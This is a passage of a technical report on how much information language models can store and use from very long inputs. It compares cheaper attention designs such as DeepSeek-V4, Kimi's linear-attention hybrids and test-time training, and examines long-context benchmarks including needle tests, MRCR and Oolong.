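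The number of bits a model can store per weight depends on the task. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) recounts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for models that learned random labels. Tan, Du and Feng followed up the work of Morris and colleagues in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026). They trained either a whole small model or only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise frozen model. They also trained input vectors placed in front of the text, and these vectors stored far less information per number.

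| What stores the information | Test material | Bits per stored number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a new model (Morris and colleagues) | Random tokens | 3.5–3.8 |
| Weights (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Artificial facts | 2 |
| Weights (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | Random labels | 0.8 |
| All weights of an already trained model (Tan and colleagues) | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| LoRA adapter (Tan and colleagues) | Random tokens | 2.0–3.4 |
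| 190 input vectors, very small model (Tan and colleagues) | Random tokens | 0.19 |
| One input vector, Llama 3.1 8B (from Kuratov and colleagues' data) | English books | 1.2 |

At 3 bits per token, the 45 billion tokens of arXiv contain about 135 billion bits. A model that stored nothing else could hold them in 38 billion weights at 3.6 bits per weight, or 68 billion at 2 bits per weight. This is a long extrapolation because Morris and colleagues measured the capacity for random strings on models with fewer than 7 million weights. Filling the capacity is also slow. Tan and colleagues' adapters needed 256,000 training steps to come close to their limit, and some processed each string tens of thousands of times. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorize individual examples until their capacity is full, then begin to replace them with general patterns.

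Kuratov and colleagues tested how much text a single soft token can carry. They left the model's weights unchanged and used gradient descent to adjust one input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens from English books but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by almost the same amount in both cases, about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words, so the limit depends on how much information the text contains, not on its length. The vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at the usual precision, so the model could use only about 7% of the space.

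In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the test used by Kuratov and colleagues, which counted a text as recovered if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly when given the true preceding tokens at every step. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. At 1,568 tokens, accuracy was 99.96% by the old method and 40% in free generation. Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the text one token at a time until perfect recovery failed. The perfectly recovered texts still averaged 1,438 tokens and about 4,400 bits of information.

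A compression ratio of 1,438 is far above the 100 that the company's archive requires, but the resulting vector is useful only for reciting the text. When Tarasov and colleagues placed it in front of the original text, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of choosing the right continuation fell from 62% to 41%, even though the model could still read the text. On a test that required written answers, the score dropped to almost zero. A random vector in the same position did little harm. The optimization had found a vector that makes the model produce a certain sequence of words but disturbs the computations the model needs to reason about them.

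### Rereading and applying

All the memory bounds assume that the original text is unavailable after compression. Most organizations keep it on disk, where 100 million tokens take up only about 400 MB. The compressed version can then omit details if it records where to find them. Thirteen bits are enough to identify one of the 6,250 papers in a corpus of this size. Colaco and Lahjouji treat the ability to recover discarded material as one of the most important properties of a memory. This ability helps only if the model detects that something is missing, which it may not be able to do when the compressed version contains no trace of the detail.

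Applying knowledge can also require much less information than recalling the words. A million worked multiplications with random factors contain millions of random digits, and exact recall requires all of them. A short multiplication program can solve all of these problems and any new ones. Research literature lies between this case and the telephone directory. The astronomy model of de Haan and colleagues may be an example, since it retained the subject but not the authors' names. A few physical laws connect many astronomical facts, whereas nothing in a paper's identifier helps predict who wrote it.

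No theorem gives the minimum memory needed to understand a field. Proving one would require a precise list of the problems that someone who understands the field can solve, with the probability of each. Even for exact recall, no general procedure can find the shortest description of a given text. Proofs therefore cannot settle whether a model could compress a company's archive a hundredfold and still use it as well as the original.

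## Experiments with cheaper forms of attention

The worst-case proofs still allow a cache that is smaller by a constant factor, and developers of open models have used this to reduce the memory and computation that long contexts require. They use three methods, usually in combination: storing a smaller entry for each token, reading only part of the cache at each step, and replacing the cache with a recurrent state of fixed size.

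Llama 3.1 405B already has smaller entries because its query heads share keys and values. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use, makes them smaller still. Each layer stores one short vector per token and computes the keys and values of all heads from it when needed. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) gives the vector's length as 576 numbers in Moonshot's Kimi models, compared with 2,048 numbers per token in each layer of Llama. MLA does not reduce the number of entries, so every layer still stores a million of them for a million tokens.

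### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with open weights and a context window of one million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two versions. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both merge the cache entries of neighboring tokens, so the cache holds fewer entries than there are tokens in the text. The first two of V4-Pro's 61 layers use Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), and the rest alternate between Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) and HCA.

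A CSA layer works as follows:

1. It computes two candidate entries, A and B, for every token.
2. After every four tokens it forms one merged entry. This is a weighted sum of eight candidates, the A entries of these four tokens and the B entries of the four before them. The weights depend on the content and on the position within the group. Because of the overlap, each token contributes to two merged entries.
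3. A small scoring mechanism, the indexer, has its own shorter merged keys. For each new token t it compares 64 short queries q_h with the key k_s of every merged entry s and computes

   score(t, s) = Σ_h w_h × max(0, q_h · k_s),

   where the weights w_h depend on the new token.
4. The layer selects the 1,024 entries with the highest scores (512 in V4-Flash).
5. It runs ordinary attention over the selected entries, each of which serves as both key and value, and over the last 128 tokens, which it also keeps unmerged.

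An HCA layer merges each group of 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap, and reads all the entries. It also keeps the last 128 tokens unmerged. Without this window, a token could not attend to its neighbors in a group that is still incomplete.

If a CSA layer's indexer gives a passage a low score, that layer cannot attend to the passage for the current token. But the next CSA layer makes its own selection, and the HCA layers always attend to a coarse version of the whole text.

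DeepSeek publishes the dimensions needed to calculate how many operations each step takes. Reading one entry takes 128 heads × 512 numbers × 4 = 262,144 operations, and scoring one takes 64 × 128 × 2 = 16,384.

| V4-Pro, one layer, after one million tokens | CSA | HCA |
|---|---|---|
| Merged entries stored | 250,000 | 7,800 |
| Merged entries read for each new token | 1,024 | 7,800 |
| Operations for scoring | 4.1 billion | none |
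| Operations for reading, including the window | 0.3 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Cache at 16 bits per number | 320 MB | 8 MB |

In a CSA layer, the indexer takes about 14 times as many operations to choose entries as the layer takes to read them. DeepSeek runs the indexer at 4-bit precision to speed this up. Over all layers, attention needs about 200 billion operations for a new token, about twice the 98 billion needed for the weights. Llama 3.1 405B would need 8.3 trillion operations for attention at the same length, about 40 times as many as DeepSeek's model. The total for a whole text still grows quadratically with its length, because for each new token the indexer scores every merged entry and the HCA layers read all of theirs.

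DeepSeek compares V4 with V3.2, its previous model, which already had MLA and an indexer but did not merge tokens. At one million tokens, V4-Pro needs an estimated 27% of V3.2's computation per new token and 10% of its cache. The figures for V4-Flash are 10% and 7%.

The team behind vLLM, open-source software for running language models, calculated that V4's cache at this length would take up 9.62 GiB with 16-bit numbers, compared with 83.9 GiB for a design like V3.2 with the same number of layers. V4 actually stores most of the numbers at lower precision, which halves the cache to about 5 GB. Llama's cache takes up 516 GB. If the same rate held at 100 million tokens, the 300-person company's archive would take up about 500 GB instead of 52 TB, but DeepSeek trained V4 only up to one million tokens.

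The smaller cache also makes a text easier to reuse. DeepSeek keeps the merged entries on disk and loads them when another request begins with the same text. Storing the unmerged entries for every token would take about eight times as much space. One of DeepSeek's options is to store none of them and recompute the last 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens of the shared text, which is less than 1% of a million-token text.

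V4 retrieves information less reliably from very long texts. DeepSeek tested it on MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one of them. With eight such requests, V4-Pro scored above 0.82 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens but 0.59 at one million, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek says retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and then visibly declines.

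| Test with inputs of up to one million tokens | V4-Pro, no reasoning | V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 44.7 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 76.3 |
| CorpusQA, questions about a collection of documents | 35.6 | 62.0 | 71.7 | 53.8 |

The overall MRCR score of 83.5 is presumably an average across input lengths, since the score at a million tokens is much lower. DeepSeek ran all of these tests itself.

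V4-Pro scores far higher when it reasons before answering, although the merging is the same in both modes. Many of its errors without reasoning therefore cannot come from information lost in the merging. The cause of the decline beyond 256,000 tokens is less clear, because models with full attention, which reads every earlier token, can also get worse on longer inputs. The comparison with V3.2 does not isolate the effect of attention either, because DeepSeek also changed the training data, the training algorithm and the connections between layers. DeepSeek calls the resulting architecture relatively complex and plans to reduce it to its essential parts. Based on 30 office tasks, it also considers V4-Pro less good at condensing long inputs into short summaries.

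### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention replaces the cache of a head with a matrix S. For each token with key k and value v, the head updates the matrix by

S ← S + v kᵀ,

and a later query q reads out S q. If all keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other, querying with a key returns exactly the value that the head stored with it. A key of 128 numbers allows only 128 perpendicular directions, so in a longer text the stored values begin to mix.

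Newer versions control the mixing with the delta rule,

S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ.

The head looks up what the matrix currently returns for k and adds only a correction, scaled by a factor β between zero and one, so a new value can replace an old one under the same key. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used design, also multiplies the matrix by a number between zero and one before each update, so old information fades. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate fading rate for each of the key's 128 numbers, so it can keep some information longer than the rest.

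In Moonshot's latest model, each head's matrix has 128 × 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The separate keys and values of 64 tokens would take up as much space, but the matrix stays the same size even after a million tokens. A model with only such layers has trouble retrieving details, as the theorem on copying would suggest, so most developers build hybrids. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Some hybrids keep a few layers of full attention, so their cache still grows, but more slowly. Others add only sliding-window attention, which covers a fixed number of recent tokens, so their memory stays constant.

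Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, compared a hybrid with a model that used MLA in every layer, training both on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The hybrid has 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each token. Of its 27 layers, 20 use KDA and 7 use MLA. It scored higher than the MLA model on all the tests the team reports, with a cache up to 75% smaller. With a context of one million tokens, it generated text up to six times as fast. On RULER, a collection of mostly retrieval tasks, it scored 84.3 with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the best result of the designs compared.

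The team trained small models with different ratios of KDA to MLA layers, compared their perplexity, and chose three KDA layers per MLA layer. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| KDA layers per MLA layer | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on other text |
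|---|---|---|
| 0 (MLA only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

On the other text, results for the best and worst ratios differ by only 3%. The small models also trained on sequences of only 4,096 tokens. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports that the ratio mainly affects recall and has little effect on average prediction. The table supports the choice of ratio for ordinary text, but it is weak evidence about how many full-attention layers a model needs to find a detail among a million tokens. The RULER result is better evidence on that question, but only up to 128,000 tokens.

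Developers have still adopted the ratio widely. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 models, which also have three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. Moonshot scaled its design up to Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights and a million-token window. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists full attention in every fourth layer and in layer 93. The savings even allow attempts to run hybrids on phones, and *Millie 2* (2026) describes doing so with a model that has 177 billion weights and a million-token window.

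K3 shows that hybrids work at the scale of leading models, but it doesn't show how well the linear layers retain information. Moonshot's technical report gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of the mechanism behind them, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

A recurrent state also complicates prompt caching. Unlike a KV cache, it combines all the text read so far, so after an edit the provider can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy of the state there. Kimi (2026) acknowledges that KDA makes conventional prompt caching harder and says Moonshot wrote new software for it. Moonshot evidently solved the problem well enough to discount cached input tokens on K3 by 90%, from $3.00 to $0.30 per million.

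### Learning the text while reading it

A state can hold more if it is larger than a matrix per head. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use part of the model's own weights as the state. Their method, TTT-E2E, continues to train the model on the text that a user supplies:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens, with attention limited to the most recent 8,000 or so.
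2. It calculates how well it predicted each of these tokens.
3. One step of gradient descent adjusts some of its weights to improve the predictions.
4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the adjusted weights.

Only the last quarter of the layers changes, and within each of those layers, only a part that processes each token separately. Each also has a second such part that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In tests, updating fewer layers gave too little storage for long texts, while updating half of all layers brought almost no further gain.

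In a small demonstration, an ordinary model with these updates added performed only slightly better than a model that could not remember earlier tokens. Tandon and colleagues therefore also changed the pretraining. They treat every training text as if a user had supplied it, let the model update itself while reading, and then adjust the starting weights to improve the predictions it makes after the updates. This requires gradients of gradients, which are slow to compute. On sequences of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training, training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

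Once the model is trained, the time it takes to read each token does not depend on the length of the text. A model with 3 billion weights read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, and it predicted the next token better on average at every length up to 128,000. The team's versions of Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2, another recurrent design, fell behind full attention as the text grew.

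The results were very different when the models had to find a detail. The team hid an unrelated number in a long text and asked models of seven designs, all equal in size and training, for the number. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the designs. All except full attention use sliding windows of 8,000 tokens.

| Input length | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
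| Full attention | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| One full layer per five sliding-window layers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Sliding windows only | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Gated DeltaNet with sliding windows | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| TTT-E2E | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| *Share of the text inside the last window* | *1.00* | *0.50* | *0.25* | *0.13* | *0.06* |

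The three rows above the last have nearly identical scores, all close to the share of the text that the last window covers. The models apparently found the number when it was in that window and almost never otherwise. On this task, neither the recurrent state nor the updated weights measurably improved on the window alone.

Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant. The hidden number was unrelated to the surrounding text, so storing it would not have improved the predictions that guide the updates. A detail that fits its context might be retained better. But a reader of a shared corpus may well ask about something that looked irrelevant when the model processed it, such as an odd measurement in an appendix.

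The second row seems to conflict with Kimi Linear's good retrieval score. Kimi Linear has more full-attention layers and was trained on more than eight times as many tokens, and either difference could explain the gap. Keeping some full attention makes recall possible, but the model must still learn to use that attention.

### How average loss hides lost details

Researchers usually compare designs by their loss, the average of ln(1/p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to this loss. Since most tokens are predictable from the last few sentences, the average is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the few that depend on much earlier text.

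Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a distant detail, and a model that has forgotten the detail gives that token a probability of 1% instead of 90%. The loss on that token rises by ln 90 ≈ 4.5, but the average loss rises by only 0.0045. With smaller models and 8,000 tokens, Tandon and colleagues measured a loss of 2.805 for TTT-E2E and 2.827 for full attention. That advantage of 0.022 is almost five times the penalty in the example, so a model could forget every such detail and still have the lower average loss.

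The team's own breakdown of the loss supports the same conclusion. TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention came mostly from tokens early in the text and was small near the end, where a long memory should help most. It appeared even in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had made any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only need to predict the text immediately ahead well, because later updates will adapt them. If so, much of the reduction in average loss does not come from remembering the text.

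In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues tested how well loss predicts performance on long inputs. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion weights on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then on 10 billion tokens of longer sequences. The models differed mainly in four choices that existing open models also make: whether query heads share keys and values, whether some layers use sliding windows, how the model rescales its vectors, and how long the sequences are in the first stage of training.

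At 32,000 tokens, scores on HELMET, a collection of long-input tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The loss at the end of pretraining explained only 29% of their variation, and the loss after the stage with longer sequences explained 6%. Even HELMET scores at 8,000 tokens, measured before that stage, explained only 32%.

Efficiency measures that seemed harmless separately did much more damage together. Sliding windows lowered scores by 1.1 points in a model whose heads each had their own keys and values, but by about 9 points on average in models whose heads shared them. Training three of the models on 50 billion tokens of longer sequences instead of 10 billion did not remove the differences. These models are small by current standards, and a larger one might compensate better. Still, a developer who combines several of these measures cannot rely on loss or short tests to show whether the model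 has become worse at long inputs.

### Designs that their makers do not explain

These experiments require access to the design, which some of the companies with the boldest claims do not provide. Magic, for example, did not publish how its design for 100 million tokens works.

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that appeared on December 2, 2026, and accepts four million tokens. Savant uses sparse attention that selects earlier positions by their content, and the company states that selecting and reading them both take a constant amount of computation per token. DeepSeek's indexer needs more computation per token as the text grows, because it has more entries to score. Subquadratic reports that during prefill, each of Savant's attention layers uses 23 times fewer operations than full attention at 128,000 tokens and 575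 times fewer at four million.

The waiting times fit this description. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to begin its answer after one million tokens and 45 seconds after four million, 4.4 times as long for four times the text. If the time grew quadratically, the factor would approach 16. But the announcement does not explain how the model finds the relevant positions without comparing the new token with all earlier ones, or how often it misses them. It also does not compare Savant with a full-attention model trained the same way, so outsiders cannot tell how much the selection reduces recall. If the computation grows in proportion to the text's length, Alman and Yu's conditional limit on comparing documents applies to Savant too.

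## Tests of how much of a long input models can use

Average loss doesn't show whether a model has lost particular details, so researchers have to test for them directly. They ask the model a question with a known answer about a long text, then repeat the test with longer texts. The questions range in difficulty from those that depend on a single sentence to those that depend on nearly every line.

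### How the tests are built

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester plants one sentence, the needle, in a long text and asks about it. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by the search software company Chroma, uses Paul Graham's essays as the haystack and asks, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle states that the classmate's best tip was to write every week. It shares several words with the question, and nothing else in the haystack answers it. Models soon came close to perfect scores on such items, so the test is no longer a good measure of long-context ability, as nrehiew notes in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*.

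A planted sentence can also be easy to find because it doesn't fit the text around it. Magic's HashHop test removes this clue by using only random strings, as The Decoder reported. The model reads pairs such as "a7f = 92c" and must then supply the partner of one string. In a harder version, it must follow several links in a chain of pairs in one step. Random strings cannot be compressed, so the counting argument applies in full.

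OpenAI-MRCR, which DeepSeek used to test V4, surrounds the right answer with similar ones. In an example from Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context*, the model must return the second of several poems about tapirs. It must also put a given random string in front of the poem, and scores zero if it does not. If it does, a program measures how closely the answer matches the right poem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 0.59 at one million tokens is therefore an average similarity, not the share of answers it got right.

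In NoLiMa, the question and the needle share no keywords. One question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the needle mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. According to Chroma, 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require such outside knowledge, so a model may answer wrongly because it lacks that knowledge rather than because it failed to find the needle. The model's score on a short text helps distinguish the two causes.

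Other questions require the model to follow links between passages. RULER, a set of 13 tasks, includes multi-hop questions, which need information from at least two passages. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, when one passage names the director and another gives the director's birthplace. The tester lengthens the input by adding passages that belong to other questions. GraphWalks uses a list of connections in a network instead of prose, such as "a3 → f1" and "f1 → 9c". The model must find what is a given number of steps from a starting point. In this example, 9c is two steps from a3.

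*Needle Threading* (Roberts) tested how well 17 models could follow chains of information through inputs of up to nearly a million tokens. Many models could follow several chains at once with little loss in performance. But accuracy fell as the input grew, and the length many models could use effectively was well below their stated context window.

The last type requires the model to add up evidence from the whole input. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, started from collections of short texts that people had already sorted into categories. They left out the categories, gave each text a user number and a date, and asked about totals. An item might contain thousands of text messages and the question whether spam was more common before or after a certain day. The model has to classify each message, check its date and count. For a numerical answer ŷ, when the right answer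 is y, the score is

0.75^|y − ŷ|,

so an answer that is off by one earns 0.75 and one that is off by five earns 0.24. One ambiguous text could spoil many totals, so the team removed every text that two fairly weak models had both misclassified.

The second half of *Oolong* uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. Fans had counted dice rolls and spells by hand, and their counts provide the answers to questions such as how many spells of a certain kind the players cast. Inputs range from one episode, about 55,000 tokens, to 24 episodes, or 1.3 million.

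### Separating length from difficulty

Longer inputs often pose harder problems. A longer GraphWalks item, for example, describes a larger network to search, so a lower score doesn't show that length itself caused the drop. To isolate the effect of length, Chroma kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the amount of text around them.

It wrote eight needles for each of two haystacks, Graham's essays and a set of arXiv papers. It graded how closely each needle resembled its question by converting both into vectors with five models and averaging the similarities. It also checked that the haystacks contained no other answer. It then tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions.

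In short inputs, the better models found even the needles that least resembled the question. In long inputs they missed more needles, and accuracy fell fastest for the least similar ones. The questions were not too hard for these models, since they had answered the same ones correctly in short inputs. Chroma's other experiments also varied one factor at a time.

| What Chroma changed | What stayed the same | Result |
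|---|---|---|
| One or four misleading sentences added | Question and needle | One lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs |
| Order of the sentences in the haystack | The sentences themselves | Models did better when the sentences were shuffled |
| Irrelevant chat history removed, leaving about 300 of 113,000 tokens | Question and relevant passages | Much higher accuracy on the short version |
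| Number of words to copy, from 25 to 10,000 | The instruction | More errors in longer texts |

In one question from the chat histories, the user asked how many days passed between attending a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, but it did. Claude models often declined to answer when several sentences seemed to fit the question, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Confident wrong answers are worse for someone who relies on a shared archive, because nothing indicates that they are wrong.

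In a simple copying task, the model has to repeat a text like "apple apple apple" in which one word is changed, for example to "apples". Gemini 2.5 Pro began to insert words that were not in the input at around 500 to 750 words, far below its context limit. Because the output grows with the input, the errors may come from writing a long output rather than from reading a long input.

Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, because its software selects passages so that models can work with short ones. But it published its code, and its comparison between short and long versions of the same question is sound. The scores are out of date, since the models are several generations old and usable length was already rising quickly in Epoch AI's data.

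### When nearly every line matters

Most models that Bertsch and colleagues tested scored below 50% on *Oolong* with inputs of 128,000 tokens. To find out which step was too hard, the team gave four models an easier version that labeled every text with its category, so the models only had to select and count. Their scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain did not consistently grow with input length. Misclassified texts therefore explain little of the decline in scores as inputs get longer.

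Much of it came from questions that the models never answered. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its allowance of reasoning tokens on 64% of the items built from short texts, although the input filled only a quarter of its window. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45% of the items at that length but on only 11.8% at 512,000 tokens, a drop the team could not explain. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing on these items. It tried to classify the texts one by one and ran out of room. About a quarter of a sample of its reasoning records included debate over whether the task was possible.

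OpenAI's models left more questions unanswered. GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions at 256,000 tokens and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total. GPT-5.2 got 52.8% of its attempts right but attempted only 32% of the questions, so it answered 17% of the total correctly. That is less than half of GPT-5's score, even though GPT-5.2 does very well on MRCR.

A higher reasoning setting improved GPT-5-nano's scores only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens. Longer inputs may leave the model too little room to write down a category for every text.

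A program could avoid the problem by having a model classify each text separately and then counting the results itself. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that users tend to upload many documents at once and simply ask their question. The game transcripts are harder to divide up, because the players may discuss one spell over many turns, return to it an hour later, or decide afterwards that it never happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro maintained their scores on long transcripts, so their collapse on the short texts was specific to items in which almost every line affects the answer.

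### Scores in late 2026

The newest models in *Oolong*'s results are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Recent scores on other tests come mainly from models that are smaller or somewhat older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Subquadratic compared its Savant with several of these smaller models on AA-LCR, an Artificial Analysis test with questions about sets of documents totaling roughly 100,000 tokens.

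| Model | Test | Input tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubQ Savant | AA-LCR | about 100,000 | 84.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | AA-LCR | about 100,000 | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AA-LCR | about 100,000 | 82.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AA-LCR | about 100,000 | 81.8 |
| Gemini Hydrogen | AA-LCR | about 100,000 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR | up to 1 million | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MRCR | 1 million | 59 |
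| N-3-Super 120B, base version | RULER | 1 million | 71 |
| SubQ Savant | RULER | 4 million | 92.6 |
| Fern 0.1 | Single retrieval | 10 million | 100 |
| Fern 0.1 | Multi-key retrieval | 10 million | 90 |
| Fern 0.1 | Multi-hop questions | 10 million | 45 |

With inputs of around 100,000 tokens, even inexpensive models now answer four out of five questions that draw on several documents. Four of the five models are within three points of each other, so AA-LCR now barely distinguishes them. The results at a million tokens and above are more scattered. The figure for N-3-Super comes from an aggregator, Wizwand's *Long Context on RULER 1M*, and is for a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

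Savant's 92.6 is an average over RULER's 13 tasks, eight of which test retrieval. If Savant scored 100 on those eight, it would average 81 on the other five. A model could also get the same average by scoring 4 on one task and 100 on the other twelve. Subquadratic reports a score of 68 on LongBench V2, which requires more understanding and has inputs of 8,000 to two million tokens.

Fern has the longest window of the models in the table. Its maker, Mirendil, is a San Francisco company that builds tools for AI research. Mirendil (2026) describes ten million tokens as enough for days of an agent's work. In multi-key retrieval, the input contains many planted facts of the same form, and the model must return the one that matches a given label. Fern's reported scores are much lower on multi-hop questions than on this task. A score of 45% is hard to interpret without the same model's score on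 short inputs, because models also make mistakes on multi-hop questions when the text is short.

The ten million tokens may also hold less text than one would expect. According to 杨 (2026), in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, they hold about 23 MB of code, or nearly 500,000 lines, which works out to 2.3 characters per token. At the usual four characters per token, the same code would take fewer than six million tokens, although code generally splits into shorter tokens than prose.

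杨 also reports that Mirendil used RULER as a basic check of Fern's long context and plans to publish fuller results. Outsiders could not yet repeat the check in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) described access to Fern as "coming soon".

### Why accuracy falls with length

One explanation is a shortage of long training examples. Papers and even most novels are far shorter than a million tokens, so training text seldom includes a word that depends on something half a million tokens earlier. nrehiew points out that a model trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens is unlikely to be able to use all of a million-token window. Savant's result fits this explanation, since Subquadratic trained it on sequences of several million tokens. But Savant also uses a different form of attention, so its score can't show which of the two mattered.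 More training on long text also doesn't fix every model. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, the differences between designs remained after five times as much training on longer sequences.

Another explanation is the way models represent position. The attention formula by itself ignores word order, so most models rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The product of a query and a key then reflects the distance between their tokens. Some pairs of numbers in each query and key rotate quickly with position and others slowly. If the slowest pair needs 60,000 tokens for a full turn, two tokens in a training sequence of 32,768 tokens are never much more than half a turn apart. Tokens 50,000 apart produce an angle for that pair that never occurred in training.

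Developers deal with this by rescaling the angles. Chroma used one such method, YaRN, to extend Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. Unfamiliar angles can explain why a model fails beyond the lengths it was trained on, but they explain gradual decline within the window less convincingly. Chroma tested the needle at eleven positions, each at a different distance from the question, and found no notable difference between them. In the copying task, however, models placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning.

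The third explanation follows from the fact that the shares of attention add up to one. Suppose that the needle is a single token whose score is higher by Δ than the score of each of n other tokens. Its share is then

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n).

With Δ = 10, the needle gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000, and 2% among a million. A model can keep the needle's share constant by raising Δ, and a text that is a thousand times longer requires an increase of only ln 1,000, or about 7. A distractor that scores as high as the needle is a harder problem, because raising both scores does not help. Longer texts usually contain more such distractors.

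Experiments support the idea that distractors make long inputs harder to use. Chroma found that misleading sentences hurt performance more in longer inputs. In Chroma's Latent List test, the model carries out a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the program with operations that cancel out lowers scores more than padding it with print commands, so scores depend on the kind of filler as well as the amount.

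*UNREAL* (Ginsburg, 2026) removes distractors by using a language model's internal representations to select the passages that seem relevant to a question. The same model then answers from only those passages. At 128,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on NoLiMa from 1.0% to 24.8%. The model's weights did not change, so its internal representations already contained some of the information needed to find the right passage, even though the model almost never used it when reading the whole text. Removing passages also shortens the input, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of distractors from that of length. On another test, LV-Eval, the score rose only from 50.0% to 54.7% at 256,000 tokens, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

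None of the three explanations accounts for Chroma's result with shuffled sentences. Models did better with the shuffled haystack than with the original, although both have the same length and the same sentences competing for attention. Chroma suggests that a text's structure influences how attention works over long inputs, but did not investigate the mechanism. *Oolong* adds a cause of failure that has little to do with finding information, which is that the models it tested often ran out of room to reason or gave up.

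### What planted facts leave out

Testers plant facts because they then know the answer, and the model cannot have learned it in training. Real texts may have been in the training data. ∞Bench, one of the tests that Mai and Attia use, includes questions about the plots of novels, and its designers replaced the main characters' names so that models could not answer from memory.

But a planted fact has no connection to the rest of the text. In a real corpus, a new measurement may weaken the conclusions of ten earlier papers, and a useful reader would notice this without being asked. All of the tests described here give the model a question, so they don't measure whether it would notice such a connection unprompted. They also don't measure whether a model can learn a skill from a document, which requires different experiments.

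A result that fifty papers mention is easier to find than a sentence that occurs once, so needle tests may underestimate how well a model would do on a research literature. But if the papers report slightly different versions of the result, the task is closer to MRCR, and MRCR scores are the better guide.

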